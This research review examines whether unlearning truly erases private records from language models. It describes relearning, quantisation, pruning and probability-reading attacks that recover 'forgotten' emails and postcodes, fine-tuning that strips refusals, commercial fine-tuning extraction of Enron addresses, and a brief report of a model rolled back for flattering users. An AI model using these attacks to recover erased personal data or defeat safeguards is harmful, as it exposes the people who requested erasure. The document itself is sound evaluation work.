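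A further experiment suggests that the attack can recover birthdays when they remain in the weights. Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half, so the information had to still be in the weights. They also trained the model to retain other people's birthdays, so that it had to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and training on $T$ brought it back to 83%.

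The test depends heavily on clean data. In an early version of the birthday set, a few names appeared twice with different years, and the attack recovered the birthdays after all three unlearning methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and training on incorrect answers disappeared. They don't explain why so few entries had such a large effect.

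### Why relearning time needs a baseline

Deeb and Roger object to relearning time because, without a reliable baseline, the number of fine-tuning steps doesn't show whether the facts were still hidden in the model or the attack taught them. A developer can also raise that number by making the model harder to fine-tune, without removing any facts.

When the facts are independent, scoring held-out facts avoids both difficulties, because a model without the information should score at chance. The attacker can also train for as long as they like, since extra steps on $T$ cannot teach the facts in $V$.

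But this makes Deeb and Roger's test useful mainly for detecting whether information is present, rather than for measuring how much data and compute it takes to recover. The attacker has four-fifths of what the developer tried to erase. In *PrivUn*, the attacker had 50 examples, compared with roughly 4,100 private records. A method could fail Deeb and Roger's test and still be quite hard to defeat for someone with only a handful of records.

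Later work uses the held-out score to compare methods. For its comparisons at matched accuracy, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* saves each unlearned model after every epoch and attacks every copy by training on $T$. It also limits how much worse each model may become at predicting ordinary text, so a method cannot rank well by damaging the model overall.

### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

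Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts learned that way easier to remove. If they are right, many tests of private-data unlearning overstate how well the methods work, because they use fine-tuning to teach the model the private data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the Enron emails, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on name–address pairs. Developers would more often need to remove addresses that a model learned in pretraining.

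How often the model saw a fact may explain part of the difference. The accession of Juan Carlos I, one of the event questions, must appear in thousands of documents, while the invented Aidan Li's birth year appeared in a few generated sentences. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested frequency directly in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating about a sixth of them ten times as often as the rest. They then applied unlearning to questions and answers about these people's employers. In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both the frequent and the rare biographies. But when completing sentences from the biographies, the model kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the frequent ones. Larger models retained even more of the biographies while failing the questions.

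Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo-7B, whose public training data let them count how often each fact occurred. For capitals, book authors and assorted Wikipedia facts, the typical frequent fact occurred at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. Frequent facts were consistently harder to unlearn. The study did not try to recover the facts by fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about recovery, but it suggests that an address in one stray email may behave like a random birthday, while an address in a signature that the model saw hundreds of times may behave more like a capital city. A benchmark could report results for rare and frequent facts separately.

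Another difference is that a model's other knowledge can help it infer most pretrained facts. The options for Juan Carlos's accession were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. A model that had lost the date but still had the fact that Franco died in November 1975 could infer the answer. Deeb and Roger used a model that was never taught the facts to check for guessing only in the birthday experiment, because there is no Llama model that lacks knowledge of just these historical events. Some of the 88% may therefore come from inference. A model would have no comparable facts to help it reconstruct kestrel41@postbox.example, so the figure may not apply to private records.

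Records can be hard to remove even when a model learned them in fine-tuning. In *PrivUn*, an attacker recovered more than half of the Enron records after gradient ascent (GA), far more than the retrained model could produce by guessing. One possible reason is that the unlearning was mild. Chen and colleagues chose settings that preserved the model's general performance, and when they unlearned half of the records instead of a fifth, the recovery rate after GA fell to 30.82%.

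The direct test would be to unlearn private records in the pretraining data and then apply the split into $T$ and $V$. However, it is hard to find enough records that the model has memorized. Luo and colleagues prompted GPT-J, whose pretraining data included the Enron emails, using people's names. Their four prompt templates produced only 28 correct email addresses in total, half of them at general providers such as Hotmail. Prompts containing the text just before each address produced 333, which is enough for a small version of the test. The often-repeated addresses that Makhlouf and colleagues extracted would be another source.

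### Subtracting what a retrained model can guess

Real addresses are partly guessable, so for them chance is the wrong baseline. A retrained model supplies a better one. Suppose that the attacker can recover a share $m$ of the records from memory, and that the fine-tuned model guesses any other record correctly with probability $g$. The observed recovery rate is then

$$R = m + (1-m)\,g \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{R-g}{1-g}$$

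A retrained model has no memory of the records, so its recovery rate is $g$. Dividing $m$ for the unlearned model by $m$ for the original one cancels the $1-g$ and leaves

$$\frac{m_{unlearned}}{m_{original}} = \frac{R_{unlearned} - R_{retrained}}{R_{original} - R_{retrained}}$$

This is 0 if fine-tuning recovers no more than guessing would, and 1 if it recovers as much as from a model with no unlearning. Applied to the Enron records in *PrivUn*, with 20% of them known to the developer unless stated otherwise, it gives:

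| Model | Epochs of attack | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 3 | 0.22 | 0 |
| GA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GA, 50% known | 10 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| GA with KL penalty | 3 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| NPO | 3 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| DPO | 10 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| RMU | 10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 1.12 | 1.15 |

Correcting for guessing hardly changes the results for GA and NPO, but it matters a great deal for RMU. Before the correction, the attack on RMU seems to recover almost a third of what it gets from the original model, but guessing could account for nearly all of that.

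Unlearning cannot add private data to the model, so DPO's ratio of 1.11 must have another cause. The attacker trained the DPO model for ten epochs and the original for only three, which may have pushed the ratio above 1. But this difference is not the whole explanation, because "I don't know" training and GA with a KL penalty also have ratios above 1 after three epochs, the same number as the original.

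The result for GA with a KL penalty is more worrying. This method barely changed the model. When asked directly, the model still gave 12.20% of the known addresses, compared with 14.53% for the original over the whole set. Yet fine-tuning on the same nominal budget recovered 5.5 points more. If two nearly identical models can differ by that much, the corrected ratios in this experiment are uncertain by at least 0.1, and RMU's 0.11 can't be distinguished from zero. RMU also has no control with a matching budget.

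The formula assumes that a model remembers guessable and unguessable records equally well. But addresses built from names may be easier to memorise as well as to guess. In that case, subtracting the retrained model's whole score removes some memorised records along with the guessed ones, and RMU's true ratio could be closer to the uncorrected 0.30. A better method would be to run the attack on the retrained model first, discard every record it gets right, and score the other models only on the remaining records.

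The ratio can be unusable even when every model gets the same attack budget. Chen and colleagues attacked every GPT-2-Large model for ten epochs, but the original and retrained models ended up less than five points apart. Dividing by such a small difference gives meaningless ratios of −4.2 for GA and 3.0 for training on random labels. A benchmark should therefore report the gap between its original and retrained models along with any ratio.

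On TOFU, where guessing explains few of the correct answers, the corrected ratio is much higher for records that the developer had unlearned (0.61 after GA and 0.91 after NPO) than for the other records (0.17 and 0.38). The lower figures may be more reliable, because the unlearned records may overlap with the attacker's examples.

### An experiment with true controls

Small image classifiers take little compute to retrain, so an experimenter can give the control the same attack as every other model. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues did this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using networks that sort photographs into ten classes. In their main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They applied about a dozen unlearning methods, then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures, and measured accuracy on forgotten pictures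 that the attack had not used.

Unlearning often cut accuracy on the forgotten pictures of unusual aeroplanes to around 50%, about the same as for a network retrained without them. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures, then raised accuracy on them to nearly 100% for several methods. The retrained network stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. This control rules out the explanation that the thousands of ordinary aeroplanes in the retain set taught the network to recognise the unusual ones.

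The control also showed a small teaching effect. When the attacker added 100 forgotten aeroplane pictures, the retrained network's accuracy on the other forgotten aeroplane pictures rose slightly. Accuracy did not rise this way when the forget set instead held unusual pictures from all ten classes. Unusual pictures from different classes have little in common, so they are closer to independent facts.

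The experiment could not distinguish the unlearned networks from the retrained one when the pictures were typical. A network could recognise a typical aeroplane without having seen that picture, so the retrained network was almost perfect before any attack, and all the unlearned ones behaved like it. The same happened with randomly chosen pictures, because most pictures are typical. A test of private-data unlearning will have this problem if most of its addresses can be guessed from their owners' names.

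### When the name gives the address away

Luo and colleagues measure how much of an address the prompt already reveals. They strip out spaces and punctuation and find the longest run of characters that the prompt $p$ and the private string $s$ share:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest shared run}}{\text{length of } s}$$

For email addresses, they calculate this separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, leaving out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores weighted by length. With the prompt "name: Ines Corvane, email:", the address ines.corvane@gmail.com scores 0.94 because the prompt contains all eleven letters of the first part and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". With the same prompt, kestrel41@postbox.example scores 0.19.

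They then count a correct answer as evidence of memorisation only if the score is below some threshold $\tau$:

$$HR(\tau) = P\big(\text{correct answer} \mid c(s,p) < \tau\big)$$

In the largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, prompts containing the text that precedes an address produced 527 correct addresses. The average score was 0.90 for the correct addresses and 0.50 for the failures. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the phone number successes came from prompts that already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

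The strongest evidence comes from 16,826 cases with addresses that were not in the training data. At every threshold, the model succeeded on them at almost the same rate as on addresses it had trained on, so being in the training data made little difference for most of the addresses it got right.

A model may still have memorised a name-based address, but a correct answer cannot show whether it did. A low threshold excludes some memorised addresses to be sure about the rest. This is sensible in a test for memorisation, but it would undercount the people whose addresses an attacker can obtain.

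The measure also needs to be changed for fine-tuning attacks, because it is based only on the prompt. It gives icorvane@enron.com a score of just 0.62, since the prompt contains neither the domain nor the convention of using an initial. An attacker's examples would teach the model both, which may be why recovery in *Janus* was so much lower for addresses outside enron.com. The score could count the attacker's examples as part of the prompt, or the experimenter could use random addresses.

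### What multiple-choice questions overstate

Deeb and Roger's scores come from questions with four options, which a model can often answer without being able to write the fact down. Part of each score also comes from lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% after fine-tuning, a ratio of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 70.4%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratio to 83%. The same correction reduces a ratio below 35% to nearly zero, so it widens the gap between the event dates and the birthdays.

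Partial knowledge can also raise multiple-choice scores substantially. A model that retains only someone's approximate age may rule out two of four birth years, which raises its expected score on that question from 25% to 50%. Models sometimes pick the right letter and then write gibberish or an explanation that contradicts it.

Krishnan and colleagues found a large gap between recognising and producing facts. In cases where unlearning lowered OLMo's score on written answers about frequent facts, its score on a true-or-false version of the questions, calculated from token probabilities, stayed above 99% of its original level. An attacker who wants an unknown address has to produce it without a list of options. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits of information, while producing a random string as long as "kestrel41" takes about 46.

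Multiple-choice questions are good for checking whether any trace of a record is left, because they can detect traces too weak for the model to write out the record. An exact match with the whole address, as in *PrivUn*, is a better measure of the share of people whose data an attacker could obtain.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A low score after one attack does not prove that a fact is gone. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network. Training on $T$ would recover the facts in $T$ but leave those in $V$ hidden, so the test would wrongly suggest that the facts in $V$ had been removed.

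Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then made it unlearn some of this data. They first tried to recover the data by quantisation, storing the weights with fewer digits. This had brought back unlearned general knowledge in earlier work, but here it recovered little private data. Someone who tried only quantisation might have wrongly concluded that the data was gone.

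They then read out the model's probabilities directly, an attack that needs no training. After GA with a KL penalty, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But when they considered only letters and digits and took the *least* probable one at each position, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes, because GA had pushed the true characters to the bottom of the ranking. Random guessing cannot explain this, since three letters and three digits make more than 17 million possible postcodes.

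These records entered the model through fine-tuning, as did the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study. A different attack might therefore also recover the birthdays that gradient difference seemed to remove.

Showing that a successful attack recovered information, rather than guessing it or teaching it again, requires a control model that never saw the targeted records. Large models rarely have one. Benchmarks that insert invented records by fine-tuning can use the model from before the insertion, but those records may be unusually easy to remove. Records from pretraining are more realistic but have no control. Li and colleagues partly addressed this problem by moving their trained adapters to a model that had never seen the targets, where the adapters produced no gain.

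The experimenter could also use control people instead of a control model. They would run the attack once, then ask the same model about people who resemble the forgotten ones, such as colleagues at the same company, but whose addresses were never in its training data. The success rate on these people estimates $g$ without retraining, much as Luo and colleagues' unseen addresses did for ordinary prompting. The experimenter would need to know what was in the training data, which developers seldom publish. The estimate would also miss anything the retain set still contains about the forgotten person. If a colleague's email quoted Corvane's address and the developer overlooked it, a retrained model would also learn the address, but the success rate on the control people would not reflect this.

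## Fine-tuning as one kind of weight tampering

Someone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it, but they can also round its weights to fewer digits, delete some of the weights, or alter the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs. Some of these other changes need no data and almost no computation. If one of them brings back Ines Corvane's email address, the data and compute needed for a fine-tuning attack are a poor guide to how safe the address is.

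### What counts as tampering

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "model tampering" to mean any change to a model's weights or activations (its hidden states). It contrasts tampering with input-space attacks, which leave the model unchanged and search for a prompt that works. A relearning attack changes the weights by fine-tuning, so it is one form of tampering.

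They tested four ways of changing the weights: full fine-tuning, LoRA, "benign" fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and pruning, which set the least important 15% of the weights to zero. They also tested two ways of changing the activations. Both add a learned disturbance to the prompt's hidden states, either where the tokens enter the model or at layer 5. The weights stay the same, so the attacker has to apply the disturbance again for every question.

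Quantisation, or rounding the weights, also fits the definition, although Che and colleagues did not test it.

### Removing a refusal and recovering a record

Much of the research on tampering is about refusals. A developer trains a model to decline harmful requests, and an attacker fine-tunes it until it complies. The attacker does not care whether the fine-tuning restored an old behaviour or taught a new one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so practical defences can at best make undoing them onerous.

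This isn't true of private records. If the weights hold no trace of kestrel41@postbox.example, no amount of tampering will produce it, except by a very lucky guess. A developer could therefore remove a record completely, and experiments on refusals cannot show whether this has happened.

Hazardous knowledge, which Che and colleagues studied, falls in between. A model may really have lost it, but an attacker can often teach it to the model again from published papers.

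### Prompts compared with tampering

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published model, for a total of 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways, five using prompts and six tampering with the model. The score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25.

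The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the methods. The last column gives scores on a conversation test, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
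| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

ELM trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge. Representation rerouting pushes the hidden states for the topic in an unrelated direction. After rerouting, the best prompt raised accuracy by two percentage points, while tampering raised it by 40, so an evaluator who tried only prompts would have found almost none of the knowledge left. Tampering completely reversed ELM's unlearning, bringing accuracy to one point above the original model's accuracy before any attack.

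TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, was the most resistant. But the model's conversation score fell to 0.12, so, as with RMU in *PrivUn*, it may simply have been too damaged to answer.

Some of the fine-tuning runs used the same biology papers that the developer had tried to erase, so part of the recovery could be new learning. A run with a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology gives cleaner evidence, because it can hardly have taught the model hazardous biology. It raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

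The main finding is that fine-tuning can undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. The listed settings also include runs of 25 and 50 steps, so not every run stayed within 16, but the one-step result does not depend on that limit.

### Counting passes

Che and colleagues compare how much compute the attacks use by counting passes through the model. A forward pass computes a prediction, and a backward pass computes the gradient.

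| Attack | What changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Prompt | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | Prompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | Prompt | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | Prompt | 630 | 0 |
| Handwritten prompt | Prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding or layer-5 disturbance | Activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | Weights | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning (all three kinds) | Weights | 1–16 | 1–16 |

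GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model answer. BEAST searches using the model's probabilities, and PAIR has another language model write and revise the prompt.

GCG uses 320 times as many forward passes as fine-tuning here, but Che and colleagues caution that the amount of arithmetic per pass varies. Fully fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model for 16 steps on batches of eight 512-token passages processes about 65,500 tokens and takes about $3.1\times10^{15}$ operations. If each of GCG's 5,120 forward passes handles a 100-token prompt, they take $8.2\times10^{15}$ operations in total, only about 2.6 times as many.

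The one-step attack can also process a lot of text in its single update. Its batch holds up to 32,768 tokens, more than twice the 15,000 that a ten-epoch attack processes with 50 private records of 30 tokens each.

### Whether tampering can stand in for unknown prompts

Che and colleagues also want to use tampering to test models that the public can reach only through prompts. Nobody can try every prompt, so the best prompt found so far shows only the minimum an attacker could achieve. Engineers similarly test buildings under heavier loads than they expect. If fine-tuning nearly always recovers more than any prompt does, an evaluator can use the amount fine-tuning recovers as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover.

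The evidence is fairly good for this one task. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. However, the 65 tests are not independent, because all the models come from the same Llama model and nearly all are successive versions from eight training runs.

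Pruning, benign fine-tuning and the two activation attacks tended to produce larger gains in models that were more vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when the prediction used four attacks. It did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack.

Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success across the 11 attacks, which suggests that a few well-chosen attacks would be enough for a benchmark. The similarity of the prompt attacks helps explain this, since their success rates had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another. The most important factor separated LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology from all the other attacks, so a benchmark should include both.

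The cautious estimate is much less reliable for private records. Tampering results did not transfer well even to another biology test from the UK institute. *PrivUn* also contains a counterexample: after unlearning with random mapping, putting solved examples in the prompt recovered more of the known records than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned model may have copied names and domains from the attacker's examples, which can't happen on a multiple-choice test where the answer is one of four letters.

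Other attacks involve neither tampering nor a clever prompt. Hu, Tian and colleagues, for example, read postcodes from the model's probabilities. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning alone might miss such a leak. It is probably safer to treat fine-tuning as one strong attack and report the highest recovery from any attack, including plain prompts.

### Rounding the weights

Quantising a model's weights from the usual 16 bits to four cuts the memory they need to about a quarter, so many people run models this way on ordinary computers. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that quantisation can also undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that try to preserve general performance kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after four-bit quantisation.

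The simplest scheme rounds each weight $w$ in a block to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the block is 200, the step is 25 with four bits and about 1.56 with eight. (Real weights are far smaller, but only the proportions matter.) With four bits, every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero.

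Unlearning usually changes the weights very little, because developers use low learning rates to avoid damaging the model. Most weights therefore round to the same value as they would without unlearning, and the rounded model behaves much like a rounded copy of the original.

The table gives ROUGE scores for how well models could continue passages from the Harry Potter books, which were the forget set.

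| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| GA with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| GA with retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| GA alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, GA with a KL penalty looks almost ideal because its score is close to the retrained model's. Four-bit rounding raises the score to 75.6 but doesn't change the retrained model's. Rounding adds no information about the books, so the text must still have been in the weights. More careful rounding schemes, which use sample text to reduce the rounding error, gave nearly the same results on a set of news articles.

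The 83% seems to come from comparing each rounded model with a rounded copy of the original. For GA with a KL penalty, for example, Zhang and colleagues report a recovery of about 89%, which matches 75.6 divided by 85.3. Measured against the full-precision original, the recovery is 76%. The rounded copy is the better baseline for judging whether unlearning survived the rounding, and the full-precision original is better for judging how much an attacker gets.

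### Why small changes disappear

The rounding explanation needs some care, because there is no sharp threshold below which a change vanishes. A weight that already lies near the edge of its interval needs only a tiny push to cross. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, a change of size $\delta$, smaller than the step, carries a weight across with probability

$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}$$

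With a largest weight of 200 and a change of 0.1, about 0.4% of weights round differently in four bits and 6.4% in eight.

*QUAIL* (2026) formalizes the explanation by stating that rounding cancels unlearning if most weights change by less than half a step. This condition is too loose, because a change of 0.4 steps meets it but would still move 40% of evenly spread weights into a different interval. The paper also measures the share of weights that end up different after rounding, which is a better guide.

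The effect of unlearning may survive rounding even when few weights cross an edge. Each weight that crosses moves by a whole step, so the average change across many weights stays about the same. But rounding destroys the fine pattern of the changes by replacing many small adjustments with a few large jumps. The experiments suggest that unlearning often depends on that pattern, though the arithmetic alone does not prove it.

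### When rounding recovers nothing

Xu and colleagues got the opposite result with their Yi-6B model. Gradient ascent had reduced its accuracy on the forget set from 78.90% to zero, and they compared five ways of recovering the information.

| Attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.00% |
| Five forget-set examples in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded questions | 0.03% |
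| A jailbreak prompt | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 78.21% |

Only fine-tuning recovered the information. Xu and colleagues conclude that recovery requires explicitly updating the weights, so they use relearning as their main test.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. The Yi model had collapsed, and its hidden states had moved a long way from the original's, so the weights had probably changed too much for rounding to hide. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing with plain GA, which left a useless model that four-bit rounding did not restore. Rounding works best against gentle unlearning, the kind that a developer would want to release. (Part of the 78.21% may be teaching, since the attacker trained on the forget set.)

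Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) support this account in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. They unlearned with LoRA, which works with learning rates of 0.0001 or more, at least ten times the usual rate for unlearning. They then merged the added matrices into the weights before rounding. For GA with a KL penalty on the Harry Potter books, this moved a measure of leakage in the four-bit model from −25.68 to −5.86, where 0 would match the retrained model.

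Khan and Sohel (2026) also report recovery after LoRA unlearning in *DurableUn*, but they rounded only the added matrices. After GA, simulated four-bit rounding raised accuracy on fictitious authors from 0.028 to 0.262. The effect disappeared when they merged the matrices and converted the whole model to a real four-bit format. Their simulation is also suspect because in eight bits it gave an accuracy of exactly zero, even for models that had forgotten little and otherwise scored about 0.6.

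Newer methods seem to withstand quantisation better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes quantisation as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning and reports a method that largely withstands it. Four-bit quantisation raised the unlearned model's score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles by 9.43 points to 28.80, below the retrained model's 35.35. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by altering hidden states, found no consistent recovery after four-bit or eight-bit quantisation.

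None of these experiments used private records. Hu, Tian and colleagues did try quantisation on such data but recovered little, possibly because rounding the weights also harms exact recall. Rounding reduced the original model's score for reciting news articles from 58.4 to 34.2, but its score for answering questions about them only from 63.9 to 54.4. An email address is useless with one wrong character, so a rounded model might retain the gist of an email but lose the address.

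Surviving quantisation is also weak evidence of removal. The Yi model resisted it perfectly and then regained almost everything through fine-tuning.

### The cost of an attack without data

Rounding requires no data and very little compute. For a model with 3.2 billion parameters, dividing, rounding and multiplying each weight takes about $10^{10}$ operations. A ten-epoch fine-tuning attack with 50 records takes roughly 30,000 times as many. Running the rounded model on one 30-token question takes about 20 times as many operations as the rounding.

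Someone who downloads an unlearned model and rounds its weights to fit it on a laptop could bring back private data without meaning to. The number of operations is therefore almost irrelevant for rounding, and the important measure is how much of the data comes back.

This affects the least-compute frontier for an attacker with $n$ records. If rounding alone recovers a share $r$, then for a model with $P$ parameters

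$$c_r^{*}(n) \lesssim 3P \quad\text{for every } n \ge 0$$

apart from the cost of asking the questions. Suppose that an evaluator tests only fine-tuning and finds that 50 genuine records are needed to recover the same share. That evaluator has overstated the data cost by 50 records. A benchmark should report what rounding recovers as a separate figure, before any result from fine-tuning.

Rounding also gives few results to plot, because an attacker can choose among only a few bit widths and rounding schemes. The attacker cannot keep rounding to recover more, so there is no number of steps to reach a threshold and no area under a curve to measure.

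Other forms of tampering differ in the data and compute they need. Pruning needs no private records, only some text to identify which weights matter, and Che and colleagues used 224 forward passes for it. Their activation attacks needed 64 questions with known answers, so a similar attack on private data would probably need genuine records, as fine-tuning does. An attacker can also combine methods. For example, training LoRA matrices on top of a four-bit model, a common way to save memory, would apply both rounding and fine-tuning.

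### Searching for the best attack on each model

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit that runs the same attacks and the same tests of safety and general ability on every model, tuning each attack separately for each model. They used it to run nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack.

From each search, they kept the run that weakened refusals most, as long as the model's score on a general exam fell by no more than 10%. Every model, including those that developers had specially hardened, lost much of its tendency to refuse under at least one attack.

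The measured strength of a defence depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence against a deliberately weak attack, and the defence cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. After a full-strength attack with its own search, the score was at least 0.82. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result under outside testing is several hundred steps.

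The toolkit can test removed knowledge too, but the published results concern only refusals. Using its procedure for private records would take two changes.

Tests of unlearning should drop the limit on how much ability the model may lose. Hossain and colleagues need the limit because a broken model may agree to a harmful request and then give a useless answer. In one case, a search without the limit produced a model that seemed very harmful but whose exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Tests for private records don't have this problem, because a recovered address is either right or wrong. An attacker who wants Corvane's address does not need the model to pass an exam, so the limit would exclude attacks that worked.

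The search also needs a control, because choosing the best of 40 runs by their true scores favors lucky runs as well as good settings. If the runs' scores differed only by chance and were normally distributed, the best of 40 would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. At the largest standard deviations Li and colleagues measured, 1.2 points with LoRA and 7.4 with full fine-tuning, chance alone would add about 2.6 and 16 points to the recovery rate, respectively.

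The evaluator could repeat the same 40 runs on a retrained model to measure how much of the result comes from luck and guessing. Alternatively, the evaluator could choose the settings using a few of the attacker's records, as a real attacker would have to, and score only the run with those settings on the held-out records.

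## Who could carry out the attack: open weights and fine-tuning services

If a developer has published an unlearned model's weights, anyone can download them and fine-tune the model on their own or rented hardware. If the weights are private, an outsider can fine-tune the model only through a fine-tuning service, where the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training. Downloaded weights allow many more kinds of attack than such a service does. Either way, the attacker also needs suitable data and a reason to use the model instead of an easier source of the information.

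### What each kind of access allows

| | Downloaded weights | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Any | The provider's, with a few adjustable settings |
| Token probabilities | All of them | None, or only those of the likeliest tokens |
| Rounding or pruning the weights | Possible | Not possible |
| Repeated attempts | Unlimited and unobserved | Paid for, and visible to the provider |
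| Screening | None that the attacker can't switch off | Often before or after training |
| After the developer corrects the model | The old copy still works | The provider can withdraw the old version |

Some of the attacks described above work only on downloaded weights. Hu, Tian and colleagues recovered postcodes by taking the least probable character at each position, which a service that returns only the most likely tokens doesn't reveal. Hossain and colleagues' search over 40 combinations of settings might be possible on some services, but the provider would see 40 jobs from the same customer.

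The last row of the table may matter most for people who ask for erasure. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because that model's weights are open and nobody can recall the copies, which are downloaded more than three million times a month. If Ines Corvane asks for erasure after an open release, the unlearned version protects her only from people who don't already have the original.

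Casper and colleagues also doubt that resistance to longer attacks would stop many people. They point out that running thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether getting the training data is much of an obstacle, but they are mostly concerned with harmful abilities, for which the data is often in published papers. Hospitals don't publish patient records, so data is probably a bigger obstacle for an attacker who wants private information.

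Developers rarely report testing for this kind of attack. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, and only the gpt-oss report covered tests in which the developer fine-tuned the model adversarially. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

### The *Janus* test of two commercial services

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. In *Janus*, Chen and colleagues used this service to try their GPT-2 attack on a much larger model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10 or 100 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails, then asked it for 1,000 target addresses. They also fine-tuned it on people and places from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and asked where other people lived. They ran the same tests on Llama-2-7b through Microsoft's Azure service, which required at least 100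 examples.

For comparison, they tried jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), both alone and with five solved examples.

| Model | Attack | Enron addresses | WikiText locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 69.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuning on 100 examples | 65.8% | 11.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Jailbreak | 0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Jailbreak with five examples | 0% | 0.7% |
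| Llama-2 | Fine-tuning on 100 examples | 0% | 4.8% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak with five examples | 0% | 0.8% |

Fine-tuning Llama-2 cost less than $20, and querying it afterwards cost $0.00067 per 1,000 tokens. At that price, asking about all roughly 4,100 private records in *PrivUn* would cost about eight cents.

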